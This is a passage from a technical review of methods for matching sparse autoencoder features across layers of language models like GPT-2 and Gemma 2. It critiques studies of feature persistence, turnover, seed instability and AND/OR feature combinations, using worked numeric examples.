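They used 100 samples each from web text, code and Wikipedia, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample. From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way did little damage to the model's predictions. The damage was smallest for web text, and predictions for code got worse at the last layer.

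However, a simpler procedure does at least as well. The team also encoded and decoded the state after layer t with that layer's SAE and used the result as the state after layer t + 1, without matching any features. Matching equalled this baseline in the later layers and did worse in the earlier ones. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, with five levels of sparsity, matching raised the prediction loss more than the baseline did. A single layer changes the state so little that the old state is a good substitute for the new one. The test shows that the permutation does limited damage in later layers, but not that it captures anything about what the layer does.

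A variation has the same weakness. The team swapped in the next layer's decoder directions only for the closest pairs and kept the original directions for the rest. The reconstruction improved as they restricted the swap to closer pairs, which they took as evidence that distance reflects meaning. But the restriction also reduced the number of swaps, so the reconstruction would improve anyway if every swap did some harm.

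Prediction loss is a poor way to compare matching methods in general. Cao and colleagues replaced features at layer 5 of GPT-2 with their matches from layer 6, using four methods. The share of pairs that a language model rated as similar ranged from 8.6% to 68.2%, but prediction loss ranged only from 3.774 to 3.785.

### Nearest neighbours and flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues' many-to-one matching is simpler. For a feature with decoder direction d, they choose the feature k at another position whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with d. They build a flow graph by repeating this search backwards:

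1. Start with a residual-stream feature at layer L.
2. Compare its decoder direction with every direction in three other dictionaries: the residual stream after layer L − 1, the attention output of layer L and the MLP output of layer L.
3. Record the best match in each dictionary, with its score.
4. Link the feature to its residual match, and to any module match above a chosen cutoff.
5. Move to the residual match and repeat, down to layer 0.

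The three scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Residual score | Attention and MLP scores | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Already present, then processed by a module |
| Low | At least one high | Created by a module |
| Low | Both low | No single match explains it |

Laptev and colleagues set the boundary between high and low similarity scores separately for each layer. Their main example starts from 24/res/14548, a particle physics feature. Most of its ancestors in the later half of the model are also about particle physics. At layer 17, the residual score falls to 0.48, while an MLP feature for gauge theories, 17/mlp/8454, scores 0.79. At layer 7, the residual score is only 0.30, while an MLP feature for datasets and classification scores 0.82. They think the MLP added something to an existing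 feature at both layers.

The layer-7 link is doubtful. A score of 0.30 is well above chance for Gemma, but a low residual score with a high MLP score fits the team's description of a newly created feature better than its description of a processed one. The path continues because a nearest-neighbour search always returns a match. It ends at 0/res/14403, a feature labelled as neglect or care in family relationships, which is an unlikely origin for a particle physics feature. For some of their steering experiments, the team cut flow graphs wherever the residual score was below 0.5. That rule would end this path at layer 17 and remove most of the feature's supposed history.

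Errors can also accumulate along a path. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of matching layer 5 of GPT-2 with layer 11. When they searched layer 11 directly by cosine, the language model rated 20.0% of the pairs as similar. When they linked the layers one step at a time, it rated only 7.8% as similar. Between layers 5 and 6, the figure was 66.2%. If each of the six steps had that success rate and no path recovered from a mistake, the expected figure would be 0.662⁶, or about 8%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation for SAE Match gives 3% and the team measured 6.8%.

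A low score at the end of a path can reflect a real change in the feature, which a flow graph is supposed to show. But the direct search often found a partner that was closer in meaning, so the far end of a long path is weak evidence of what a feature used to represent.

### The two methods on one small case

Suppose dictionary A belongs to the later layer and dictionary B to the earlier one. Each has two features, with these cosines:

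| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Nearest-neighbour matching sends both A1 and A2 to B1. In one-to-one matching, pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 0.95, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.00. The second option is chosen because its total is higher, so A1 is matched with B2, which it barely resembles, instead of its near-duplicate B1. SAE Match minimises the error of the whole assignment, so it can include a poor match even when the total error is low.

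Folding can reverse this result. If A1 and B1 have thresholds of 2 and the other two features have thresholds of 1, the first option scores 4 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.05 = 3.65 and the second scores 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.80 = 2.00. The assignment now pairs A1 with B1, although the directions haven't changed.

Many-to-one matching suits this case better if B1 has split into two more specific features in the later layer, but the links it finds depend on the direction of the search. Searching forwards from B instead matches both B1 and B2 to A1, which removes the link between A2 and B1 and adds a weak link between B2 and A1. Requiring each feature to be the other's nearest neighbour would leave only the link between A1 and B1, which is safer for finding duplicates but would miss the split.

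In practice, nearest-neighbour matching has worked better than permutations. Laptev and colleagues reconstructed the state after layer 15 from layer-14 features more accurately with nearest neighbours than with any permutation they tried. In Cao and colleagues' test on layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, cosine matching produced similar pairs 66.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for SAE Match.

### From decoder to encoder

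Decoder cosine compares what two features write, but whether the downstream feature fires depends on what its encoder reads. Combining the upstream feature's decoder with the downstream feature's encoder gives a measure of direct influence.

The derivation is short. The downstream SAE computes a pre-activation, the value before the threshold, for feature j:

z_j = e_j · x + b_j

Here e_j is the encoder direction and x is the state. Raising the activation of upstream feature i by one unit adds d_i to the earlier state. If this addition travels only through the residual connection, it reaches the later state unchanged, and z_j changes by

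Δz_j = e_j · d_i

Computing this for every pair gives the matrix W_enc^B W_dec^A. Multiplying an entry by the upstream activation gives the contribution on a particular token.

In the running example, the upstream decoder and the downstream encoder are both (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 1. An upstream activation of 5.0 therefore contributes 5.0 to the downstream pre-activation. The actual pre-activation is 4.98, because the attention and MLP modules together added (0.1, −0.1) to the state, and (0.6, 0.8) · (0.1, −0.1) = −0.02.

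The product can disagree with decoder cosine. Suppose an upstream feature has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and a downstream feature has decoder direction (1, 0) and encoder direction (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between the two decoders is 0.6, but the decoder-to-encoder product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The features write in partly similar directions, but the upstream feature does not directly help activate the downstream one. Such disagreements should be less common in Gemma 2, where *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned.

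The product leaves out everything the modules do in response to the upstream feature. The MLP may strengthen the direction, cancel it or use it to write something different. Attention may carry its effect to another token. A positive contribution won't activate the downstream feature if the total stays below the threshold. The product also doesn't show how often the upstream feature is active.

A feature can have a major role in the next layer without a large direct product with any feature there. Liu and Deng passed decoder directions through the weights that determine which tokens the next layer's attention draws on, and used the results to predict which features would strongly affect attention. Removing these features during a run changed the targeted attention far more than removing comparable features did. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 for features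 that affect which tokens a token attends to, and from 9 to 37 for features that affect how much attention a token receives.

### When two features count as the same

To decoder cosine and activation similarity, Suvorikova and colleagues add a third criterion for sameness, which is whether removing either feature changes the model's output in the same way. If the rest of the model responds linearly and in the same way on every input, the three are related by

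causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(J d_i, J d_j)

An activation similarity of 0.6 and an output cosine of 0.9 give a causal similarity of 0.54, their product. Under these assumptions, the causal similarity of two features can't exceed their activation similarity. J is the matrix that converts a small change in the state into a change in the output. Two features with perpendicular decoder directions can still have the same effect if J maps both directions to the same change in output.

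The formula applies to two SAEs at the same place in a model. For different layers, each direction needs its own matrix, because the upstream direction has more of the model left to pass through. The last factor becomes cos(J_A d_i, J_B d_j), and the same derivation works. Real models aren't linear, so the formula is only an approximation for small changes.

Sameness can also be a matter of degree. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. They give each feature a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total activation energy, then move the mass of one dictionary onto the other. The penalty is smaller for moves between more similar features. A feature can divide its mass among several partners, but each partner can receive only as much as its own mass.

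In the small case above, suppose A1 and A2 each have half the mass of their dictionary, while B1 has 90% and B2 has 10%. With cosine similarity, the optimal plan sends all of A2 and 80% of A1 to B1, and the remaining 20% of A1 to B2. If all four features had equal masses, the plan would be the same as the one-to-one assignment. SAE Match without folding therefore implicitly treats rare and common features as equally important.

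The shares can differ depending on which of the two features' mass they are measured against. In a very small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. A feature in one sent 98.75% of its mass to a feature in the other, and both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". But this accounted for only 54.76% of the receiving feature's mass. The first feature is almost entirely inside the second, which also covers other activity, and a yes-or-no match would not show this difference.

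Cao and colleagues instead use optimal transport to compare one pair of features at a time. They represent each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation strength. To compare features from two layers in the same space, they use the model's states at the target layer for both sets of tokens. The distance between the features is the minimum cost of moving one weighted set of states onto the other. Like the activation measures, this method needs text.

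### Why studies disagree about cosine

The two main studies of decoder cosine seem to disagree about its usefulness. Balcells and colleagues tried it briefly across the layers of GPT-2 small and found it "less useful on its own" than activation measures. Laptev and colleagues concluded from Gemma 2 that it is a good proxy for whether features fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, so both results are mathematically possible. How closely the two kinds of similarity agree depends on the model and its dictionaries.

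Cao and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, and cosine did almost as well as their transport method between layers 5 and 6. Raters judged 66.2% of cosine's pairs similar, against 68.2% for transport, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-2 itself is therefore probably not the problem. On Gemma 2, cosine did much worse, at 20.4% against 58.6% between layers 12 and 13. But those SAEs were trained on the MLP output, while Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs follow the residual stream from layer to layer. One MLP's output doesn't carry over into the next MLP's output, so there is less reason to expect a concept to keep its direction. Which activations the SAEs were trained on seems to matter more than which model they come from, although these tests cover only one pair of adjacent layers in each model.

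The studies also used cosine for different purposes. Laptev and colleagues took only the best match for each feature and checked whether it was active at the same time. Balcells and colleagues needed a weight for every edge in a graph, including the weaker ones. Weak cosines are much noisier in GPT-2 than in Gemma 2 2B with a 16k dictionary, because GPT-2 has a smaller state and a larger dictionary. Balcells and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1 for their activation measures. If directions were random, the same cutoff on cosine would give a feature about 70 neighbours in the next layer in GPT-2 and about 0.01 in Gemma. The best match could therefore be reliable in both models while most of the other edges in GPT-2 were meaningless.

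Balcells and colleagues were also looking for features that contain or combine others. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so unlike necessity, it can't show that one feature fires only when another does. It could therefore be good at finding duplicates and still work poorly for this purpose.

In Gemma, the cosine between features clearly carries information about whether they are active together, but other properties of the features affect it too. Laptev and colleagues grouped active residual features by which of their best matches were also active, then tested whether the cosines differed between groups. One test compared features that had only an active MLP match with features that had active MLP and attention matches. If cosine depended only on joint activity, only the attention cosines should differ. They differed in 100% of the tests, but the MLP cosines also differed in 72% and the residual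 cosines in 67%. These tests don't measure how often a particular cosine predicts the right link.

A direct comparison would compute decoder cosine and Pearson correlation for the same pairs of residual-stream features in both models, and report how well the two measures agree, separately for the best matches and for weaker ones. If the difference between the studies comes from how they used cosine, the measures should agree on the best matches in both models and disagree on the weaker pairs, especially in GPT-2.

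## Features that persist, appear or disappear

With a similarity score for every pair of features in adjacent layers, a threshold is enough to count how many features survive each step. Balcells and colleagues distinguish three cases. A feature passes through if at least one feature in the next layer is nearly identical to it. It disappears if it has no counterpart in the next layer, and it appears if it has none in the previous layer. If r(i, j) is the Pearson correlation between feature i at one layer and feature j at the next, then with their threshold of 0.95:

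i passes through if max_j r(i, j) ≥ 0.95

i disappears if max_j r(i, j) < 0.95

j appears if max_i r(i, j) < 0.95

Every feature before the last layer either passes through to the next layer or disappears. Whether it appeared at its current layer depends only on the layer before, so a feature that appears at layer 4 can be gone by layer 5 or last for the rest of the model.

### Counts in GPT-2 small

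More than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer of GPT-2 small, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

Part of this turnover may come from features that never fire, which can't correlate with anything. If the count includes them, 20% of layer 0's features are classed as disappearing for this reason alone.

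Their example of persistence is a feature for the word "panic":

| Feature | GPT-3.5's label | Pearson correlation with the next layer's feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
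| 4/17895 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

The correlations suggest that the feature hardly changes, even though its labels shift from a word to an emotion to a crisis and back. The last score also implies that the feature has a counterpart at layer 6, so it persists across more layers than the table shows.

A chain in which every link passes the threshold can still connect two features that would fail it if compared directly. If the changes at each step are unrelated, the correlation between the features in layers 0 and 5 is the product of the five scores between them, or about 0.92. In the worst case, where every change goes in the same direction, it could be as low as 0.64, because each correlation is the cosine of an angle and the five angles add up to about 50°.

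### The opposite result in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about Gemma 2 2B, where they considered the similarity between matched features significant for about five layers. They matched the features of layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of all later layers and had a language model compare the labels, scoring each pair from 1 (different) to 3 (the same). The average score fell gradually as the layers got further apart. Laptev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, summarise it as showing that most residual-stream features "remain relatively unchanged across layers".

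That summary overstates the evidence. An average of 2 could mean that every pair is possibly the same, or that half are the same and half are different. One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner, so it cannot detect a disappearance unless researchers add a cutoff. The experiment started at layer 10, which leaves out the early layers where SAE Match had found almost no pairs with the same meaning.

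The gap between 80% turnover and features that last five layers is too large for loose wording to explain. The two studies used different thresholds, measures and models, and each of these can change how long features appear to last.

A threshold of 0.95 excludes many pairs that a reader would call related. Feature 8/9666 is labelled as long number sequences and 9/12911 as phone numbers, and their Pearson correlation is 0.824. If that is the best match for both, the pair is counted as one disappearance and one appearance. A judge who compared the labels would probably answer "possibly the same". Small changes are also counted as both a disappearance and an appearance. The earlier calculation for split features implies that a feature falls below 0.95 if it loses 10% of its activation energy to another.

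For the effect of the measure, there is a second count on the same GPT-2 dictionaries. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for matches with a decoder cosine of at least 0.3, in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The table converts their results to the share of features with a match in the next layer:

| Model | Criterion | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Later layers |
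|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pearson ≥ 0.95 | Under half | Under half | Falls to about 20% |
| GPT-2 small | Cosine ≥ 0.3 | 13.2% | 84.0% | 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cosine ≥ 0.3 | 17.2% | 48.1% | Over 95% |

In GPT-2, the two measures give different results for both how much turnover there is and where it happens. Features persist best in the early layers when measured by Pearson correlation, but most are lost at the first step when measured by cosine similarity. Both results can hold for a word detector like the "panic" feature, which could fire on the same tokens before and after layer 0 while its direction in the residual stream changes completely. Cho and colleagues attribute the loss at the first step to layer 0 encoding each token's identity before attention brings in any context.

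A cosine of 0.3 is also a low threshold in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues justify it as three times the average for a random pair, which implies an average of about 0.1. But each feature has 24,576 candidate matches. If the cosines of random pairs vary around 0.1 as much as those of random directions vary around zero, the best match would reach about 0.25 by chance. The 60–70% figure is therefore better treated as a loose upper estimate of persistence than as evidence that most features pass through unchanged.

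The model matters too. With the same measure and threshold, later layers of Gemma keep over 95% of their features, compared with 60–70% in GPT-2. But even this comparison depends on what is measured. Cho and colleagues also took the 50 main directions of each dictionary and calculated how well they align with those of the next layer, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets span the same space. After the first step, GPT-2 scores above 0.9 on average, while Gemma averages about 0.5. By this measure GPT-2 is the more stable model. (Its score for the first step is 0.26, barely above the 0.22 or so that two random sets of directions would give.)

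A more extreme case is Geneformer, a model of single-cell biology rather than language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports that only 2–3% of its features match one in the adjacent layer by decoder direction, although nearly all are linked to one by activation. The few that persist are less informative, since the team could attach a biological annotation to 59.6% of layer-0 features that lasted three layers or fewer, but to only 3.7% of those that lasted longer.

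Finally, most of a layer's features can disappear even if most of the features active on an average token persist. Suppose that a dictionary has 10,000 features. Of these, 2,000 persist and each fires on 2% of tokens, while the other 8,000 disappear and each fires on 0.1%. Only 20% of the features persist, but they make up 40 of the 48 features active on an average token, or 83%.

### Which module a feature comes from

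Laptev and colleagues wanted to know where each active feature came from. They name three of the four score patterns described earlier. A feature carried over from the previous layer is "translated", one that a module changed is "processed", and one that a module created is "newborn". The fourth pattern, with no high score, leaves the feature's origin unexplained.

To test whether these patterns mean anything, they sorted features by activity:

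1. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets: web pages, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code.
2. They picked five random tokens from each sample, which gives 5,000 tokens in total.
3. For every active feature at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, they checked which of its best matches in the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output were also active on that token.
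4. They assigned the feature to one of eight groups. Seven are the possible combinations of active matches, such as "From RES" or "From RES & MLP", and the eighth is "From nowhere", for features with no active match.

"From nowhere" was the largest group overall. The groups' shares changed with depth, and Laptev and colleagues divide the model into three parts. In layers 0 to 5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" were prominent and the pattern was unsettled. In layers 6 to 15, the shares were fairly steady. From layer 16 to layer 25, the share of features that come only from the previous residual stream grew, while the share that come only from the MLP peaked around layer 18 and then shrank. They take this as a sign that the later layers create fewer new features.

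This is the opposite of the trend in GPT-2, where turnover measured by Pearson correlation rises with depth. The studies differ in model, measure and whether they count features or activity, so they don't show which difference is responsible. Applying the eight groups to GPT-2, or the 0.95 count to Gemma, would narrow down the cause.

A feature "from nowhere" may not be new. The team suggests that some of these features fire sporadically or have the wrong match. The rule checks only the nearest neighbour, so a feature can count as having no source even when its second-best match is active. In a later experiment on 13,106 active features, the team accepted any of the five nearest neighbours as a source, and many more features were classified into combined groups, especially "From RES & MLP". In the early layers, differences between dictionaries also add to the number of features "from nowhere".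 More than twice as many features are active per token at layer 4 as at layer 3, so many features at layer 4 must share a source or have none.

The shares for attention are the least certain. Few features in Gemma had an active attention match, but Laptev and colleagues had trained the attention SAEs themselves and suspect that problems in the training explain this. With Llama Scope, the groups were much more even in size and attention was prominent. The same three-part pattern appeared, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16 of 32, and the team expects the Llama Scope results to show more accurately where features come from.

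A feature can also belong to different groups on different tokens, so a single label such as "newborn" describes the feature on a particular token better than in general. A feature that came only from attention on one token had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group for attention and the residual stream combined. Laptev and colleagues conclude that researchers would need to estimate the most likely groups for every feature across many contexts.

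### Does "no counterpart" mean "gone"?

A feature without a counterpart in the next layer could be missing from the model's state, or only from the dictionary. In the second case, the concept might be in the part of the state that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this possibility by looking for the lost features in the reconstruction error:

1. They selected features with a necessity below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer.
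2. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and recorded when these features were active.
3. For each such token, they calculated the next layer's reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂.
4. They projected the error onto the lost feature's decoder direction d, which gives ε · d.
5. They plotted this projection against the feature's activation.

If the next SAE had missed the feature, the projection should grow as the activation grows. The team saw no evidence of this and concluded that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they had split or merged with others. (Their descriptions of step 2 disagree. One sets the minimum activation at 10% of the feature's maximum and another at 0.1%.)

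The conclusion goes further than the test. The state is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, so

x · d = x̂ · d + ε · d

The test covers only the error term. A direction that is absent from the error can still be in the reconstruction, where other features rebuild it. In the earlier two-number example, an upstream feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) is active at 5.0, and the state after the next layer is (3.1, 3.9). Suppose the next dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs the state exactly, with activations of 3.1 and 3.9, so the error and its projection are both zero. But the state's own projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 4.98, close to the original 5.0, so the model has kept the direction even though the next dictionary has no feature for it.

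The selection rule lets the test include features whose concept survives inside a broader one. If four equally common features merge into one, each has a necessity of about 0.25, and the rule includes all four. If a feature instead splits cleanly into narrower ones, each of them fires only when the original would have fired, so its necessity is 1 and the rule excludes the case. Splitting therefore can't explain many of the disappearances in the test.

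A more direct test would project the whole state at the next layer onto d, and compare tokens on which the upstream feature was active with similar tokens on which it wasn't. The comparison is needed because other features with overlapping directions also contribute to the projection. Similarly, a feature that seems new at layer 5 may already have been in the state at layer 4, either in the reconstruction error or spread over several features.

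### Dictionaries that disagree about the same layer

Features left unmatched in these counts may not have disappeared between layers, because two SAEs trained on the same layer can also fail to match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

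Even with more seeds, many features still have no match. Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries trained with different seeds for the Pythia MLP and found that about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary were in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good automatic explanations, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All 96 saw the same data in the same order. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

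reappearance rate = number of dictionaries with a match / 95

The average was about 0.75. Most features were near one end of the scale, so Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares vary with the model and the layer:

| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
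| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. When the team increased the training data for the GPT-2 layer-7 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Instability also affects links between layers. Using 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Some features that seem to disappear between layers would therefore probably be missing from a second dictionary for the layer where they were found.

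It is uncertain how much of the published turnover this explains. The table covers TopK SAEs, which depend heavily on the seed. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs of this type were far more consistent. At layer 7, with a similar number of active features, 0.3% of their features were unstable and 81.0% stable, compared with 9.8% and 52.2% for TopK. The ReLU SAEs reconstructed their inputs less accurately, however. JumpReLU SAEs, which Gemma Scope uses, were in between, with 3.4% unstable and 62.0% stable.

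Seed dependence may inflate the turnover that Balcells and colleagues measured, but it probably doesn't explain why later layers have more turnover than early ones. In GPT-2, instability across seeds falls from layer 4 to layer 10, while turnover rises. One possible but untested reason for the rise is that later features depend more on context, which would make it harder for two of them to match in strength on every activation.

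Unstable features tend to have less effect on the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often describe fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. A persistence count that weights every feature equally therefore gives unstable features more influence than their effect on the model justifies.

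Unstable features are more than noise, because their directions lie mostly in a smaller part of the space that is similar from one seed to the next. Each SAE divides that part up differently. If one dictionary covers a plane with two perpendicular directions and another uses the same two rotated by 45°, the best cosine between them is 0.71. At a threshold of 0.95, all the features in the first dictionary count as having disappeared and all those in the second count as new, although the plane hasn't changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial dataset with 100 known features. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 confined to a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

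### A baseline for counting persistence

A persistence count needs a baseline for how many features would lack a match even between two dictionaries trained on the same layer. The simplest way to get one is to train a second dictionary on the earlier layer with a new seed, and use the same measure, threshold and text for both comparisons. If s is the share of features with a match in the second dictionary for the same layer, and m is the share with a match in the next layer, the apparent turnover is 1 − m, but only s − m of it exceeds the baseline of 1 − s.

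Suppose that s is 60% and m is 45%. By the usual count, 55% of features disappear, but 40% would have lacked a match anyway, so 15 percentage points can be attributed to the layer. The baseline has to use the same threshold as the count. Gerasimov and colleagues' figures are for a decoder cosine of 0.7, and the stable share falls as the threshold rises, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from a count made at a Pearson correlation of 0.95.

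The definition of a match also needs care. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose measure, the share of features with any decoder match above 0.7, and a strict one that also requires the encoders to agree. The paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a match. This would be misleading in a feature graph, because features with opposite decoder directions push the state in opposite ways.

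The number of features active per input, like the seed, affects how many features match between dictionaries. Peng and colleagues studied whether features persist when a dictionary gets larger, and as a control they compared dictionaries of equal size but different sparsity. In their tests on Gemini, 76.0% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 when the number active per input changed from 32 to 128. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, the share was 50.3% when the number changed from 64 to 128. Sparsity differs by similar amounts between the early layers of Gemma Scope, so a baseline for comparing two of those layers should reproduce their difference in sparsity.

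Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. If a shared seed makes two SAEs more likely to learn the same directions, features in neighbouring layers could match better than features in two independently trained dictionaries for one layer, and m could even exceed s.

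The effect may be small. Neighbouring Gemma dictionaries differ greatly entry by entry, which suggests that training had not kept most features at their original index. The particle physics path also changes index at each of its two best-documented steps, from 6/res/2452 to 7/res/16335 and from 16/res/10649 to 17/res/8130. A simple check would be to count the matched pairs across the whole model that have the same index. About one such pair per layer would be expected by chance.

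With several dictionaries for each layer, researchers could identify individual features that appear or disappear, rather than only subtracting a baseline. A feature that recurs in nearly every dictionary for layer 4 but has a match in almost none for layer 5 is a good candidate for a real disappearance. Likewise, a feature that recurs across the dictionaries for layer 5 but is absent from those for layer 4 is a good candidate for a real appearance. Researchers would still have to test the model's state to rule out that other features had rebuilt the same direction.

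## Features that combine or become more specific

A feature with no near-identical predecessor can still be strongly linked to features in the previous layer. It may fire only when two earlier features both fire, or on only some of the tokens where one earlier feature fires. Balcells and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small. They compare features of the first kind to logic gates and describe those of the second as specialised.

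### The search for AND and OR

Researchers looked for gate-like groups by finding downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours scoring at least 0.999. They call a group an AND if the score measures necessity and an OR if it measures sufficiency.

| Relation | Upstream features, with their labels | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/9238, places in the Baltic region; 1/12192, place names, especially Estonia | 2/20513, Estonia |
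| AND | 1/1411, animals, specifically sheep; 1/13700, the word "Lamb" | 2/1218, lamb |
| OR | 0/303, organisations with "Life" in their name; 0/7012, MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | 1/17435, the term "Life" |
| OR | 1/1208, current status or ongoing actions; 1/6032, current states or occurrences | 2/4672, the word "currently" |

The argument for calling a group an AND has three steps:

1. If an upstream feature has a necessity close to 1, the downstream feature almost never fires without it.
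2. If two upstream features both have a necessity close to 1, the downstream feature almost never fires unless both do.
3. The downstream feature is therefore the AND of the two upstream features.

Step 1 is sound, although a downstream feature with fewer than 1,000 active tokens passes only if its record is perfect.

Step 2 also holds. Balcells and colleagues note that if two upstream features each have a necessity of 0.99, it is "98% necessary" that both fire. This is the worst case, in which the exceptions to the two rules fall on different tokens. With necessities of 0.999, the figure is 99.8%. They warn that larger groups are less accurate, because each additional upstream feature can add exceptions.

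Step 3 doesn't follow. High necessity shows that the downstream feature fires only when both upstream features do, but an AND gate also requires the downstream feature to fire whenever both upstream features do. Suppose two upstream features fire together on 900 tokens, and the downstream feature fires on 90 of those and nowhere else. Both necessities are 90/90 = 1, yet the downstream feature fires on only 10% of the tokens where both upstream features fire, so something else must determine which 10%.

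### The missing count

Measuring joint sufficiency would settle whether a downstream feature is the AND of two upstream features. Joint sufficiency is the share of tokens with both upstream features active on which the downstream feature is also active. The table gives four invented cases, and both necessities are 1 in each. The middle columns show the number of active tokens.

| Case | First upstream | Second upstream | Both upstream | Downstream | Joint sufficiency | Higher single sufficiency |
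|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True AND | 2,000 | 3,000 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| Counterexample | 2,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| One upstream feature inside the other | 2,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Duplicate upstream features | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true AND and the counterexample have the same necessity, sufficiency, Jaccard score and on/off correlation for every upstream-downstream pair, so no threshold on those scores can distinguish them.

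Duplicate features pass the necessity test without combining anything, since each upstream feature alone predicts the downstream one perfectly. They also pass the sufficiency test, so the same group would count as both an AND and an OR. The penalty used to train Bloom's SAEs does not strongly discourage such duplicates. It depends on the sum of the activations, so two features with the same direction at strengths 2 and 3 incur the same penalty as one feature at strength 5.

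Several published examples could be cases of this kind. If 1/12192 already fires only on Estonia, the Baltic feature adds nothing to it. Another proposed AND links 0/22068 (redesigning or altering something) and 0/24540 (construction and refurbishment) to 1/8399 (renovation of buildings). Both upstream features are at layer 0, where context has no effect, so they must respond to the same word, perhaps "renovation". They look more like two overlapping detectors for one word than two ideas that the model combines. The labels are too unreliable to settle either case, but the counts would be enough to settle both.

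A convincing AND therefore needs a high joint sufficiency and low single sufficiencies. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, measured both for features within layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE that looks for the complete set of broader "parent" features behind each "child" feature. One child responds to the word "appellant" in litigation. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. Over about 4.9 million tokens:

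- All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens (91.32%).
- The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens on which all three parents were active (98.66%).
- The child was active on at most 38.44% of any single parent's tokens.

This is close to a real AND, but it would fail the 0.999 rule. On each of 42 child tokens, at least one of the three parents is inactive, so one parent must be inactive on at least 14 of them, and its necessity is at most 0.971. The search rule can therefore reject good candidates as well as accept bad ones.

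Shen and colleagues also checked that every parent was needed. They scored how well the parents' combined contribution to the reconstruction matched the child's. The score was 0.55 for all three parents, 0.45 for the best two and 0.25 for the best one. Adding the child improved the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieved without it, so the child was not just a copy of them.

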